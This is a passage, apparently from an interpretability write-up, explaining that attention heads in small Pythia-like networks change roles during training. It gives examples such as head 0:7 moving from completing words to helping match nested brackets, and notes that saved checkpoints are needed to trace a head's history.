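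A training curve is also less independent of function than a lineage is, because researchers calculate it from the effect of a head's weights on the loss. They also need copies of the model saved throughout training, which are available for the Pythia models. They can't reconstruct a head's history from the finished weights alone.

Heads can also change roles during training, so a label based on what a head does early can be wrong by the end. At step 8,500, head 0:7 in the first of the four small networks helped complete words such as "transactions" and "transformation". By step 50,000 it had largely stopped doing so and instead helped a head in the next layer match nested brackets. The two previous-token heads also started in a different role, predicting common phrases.
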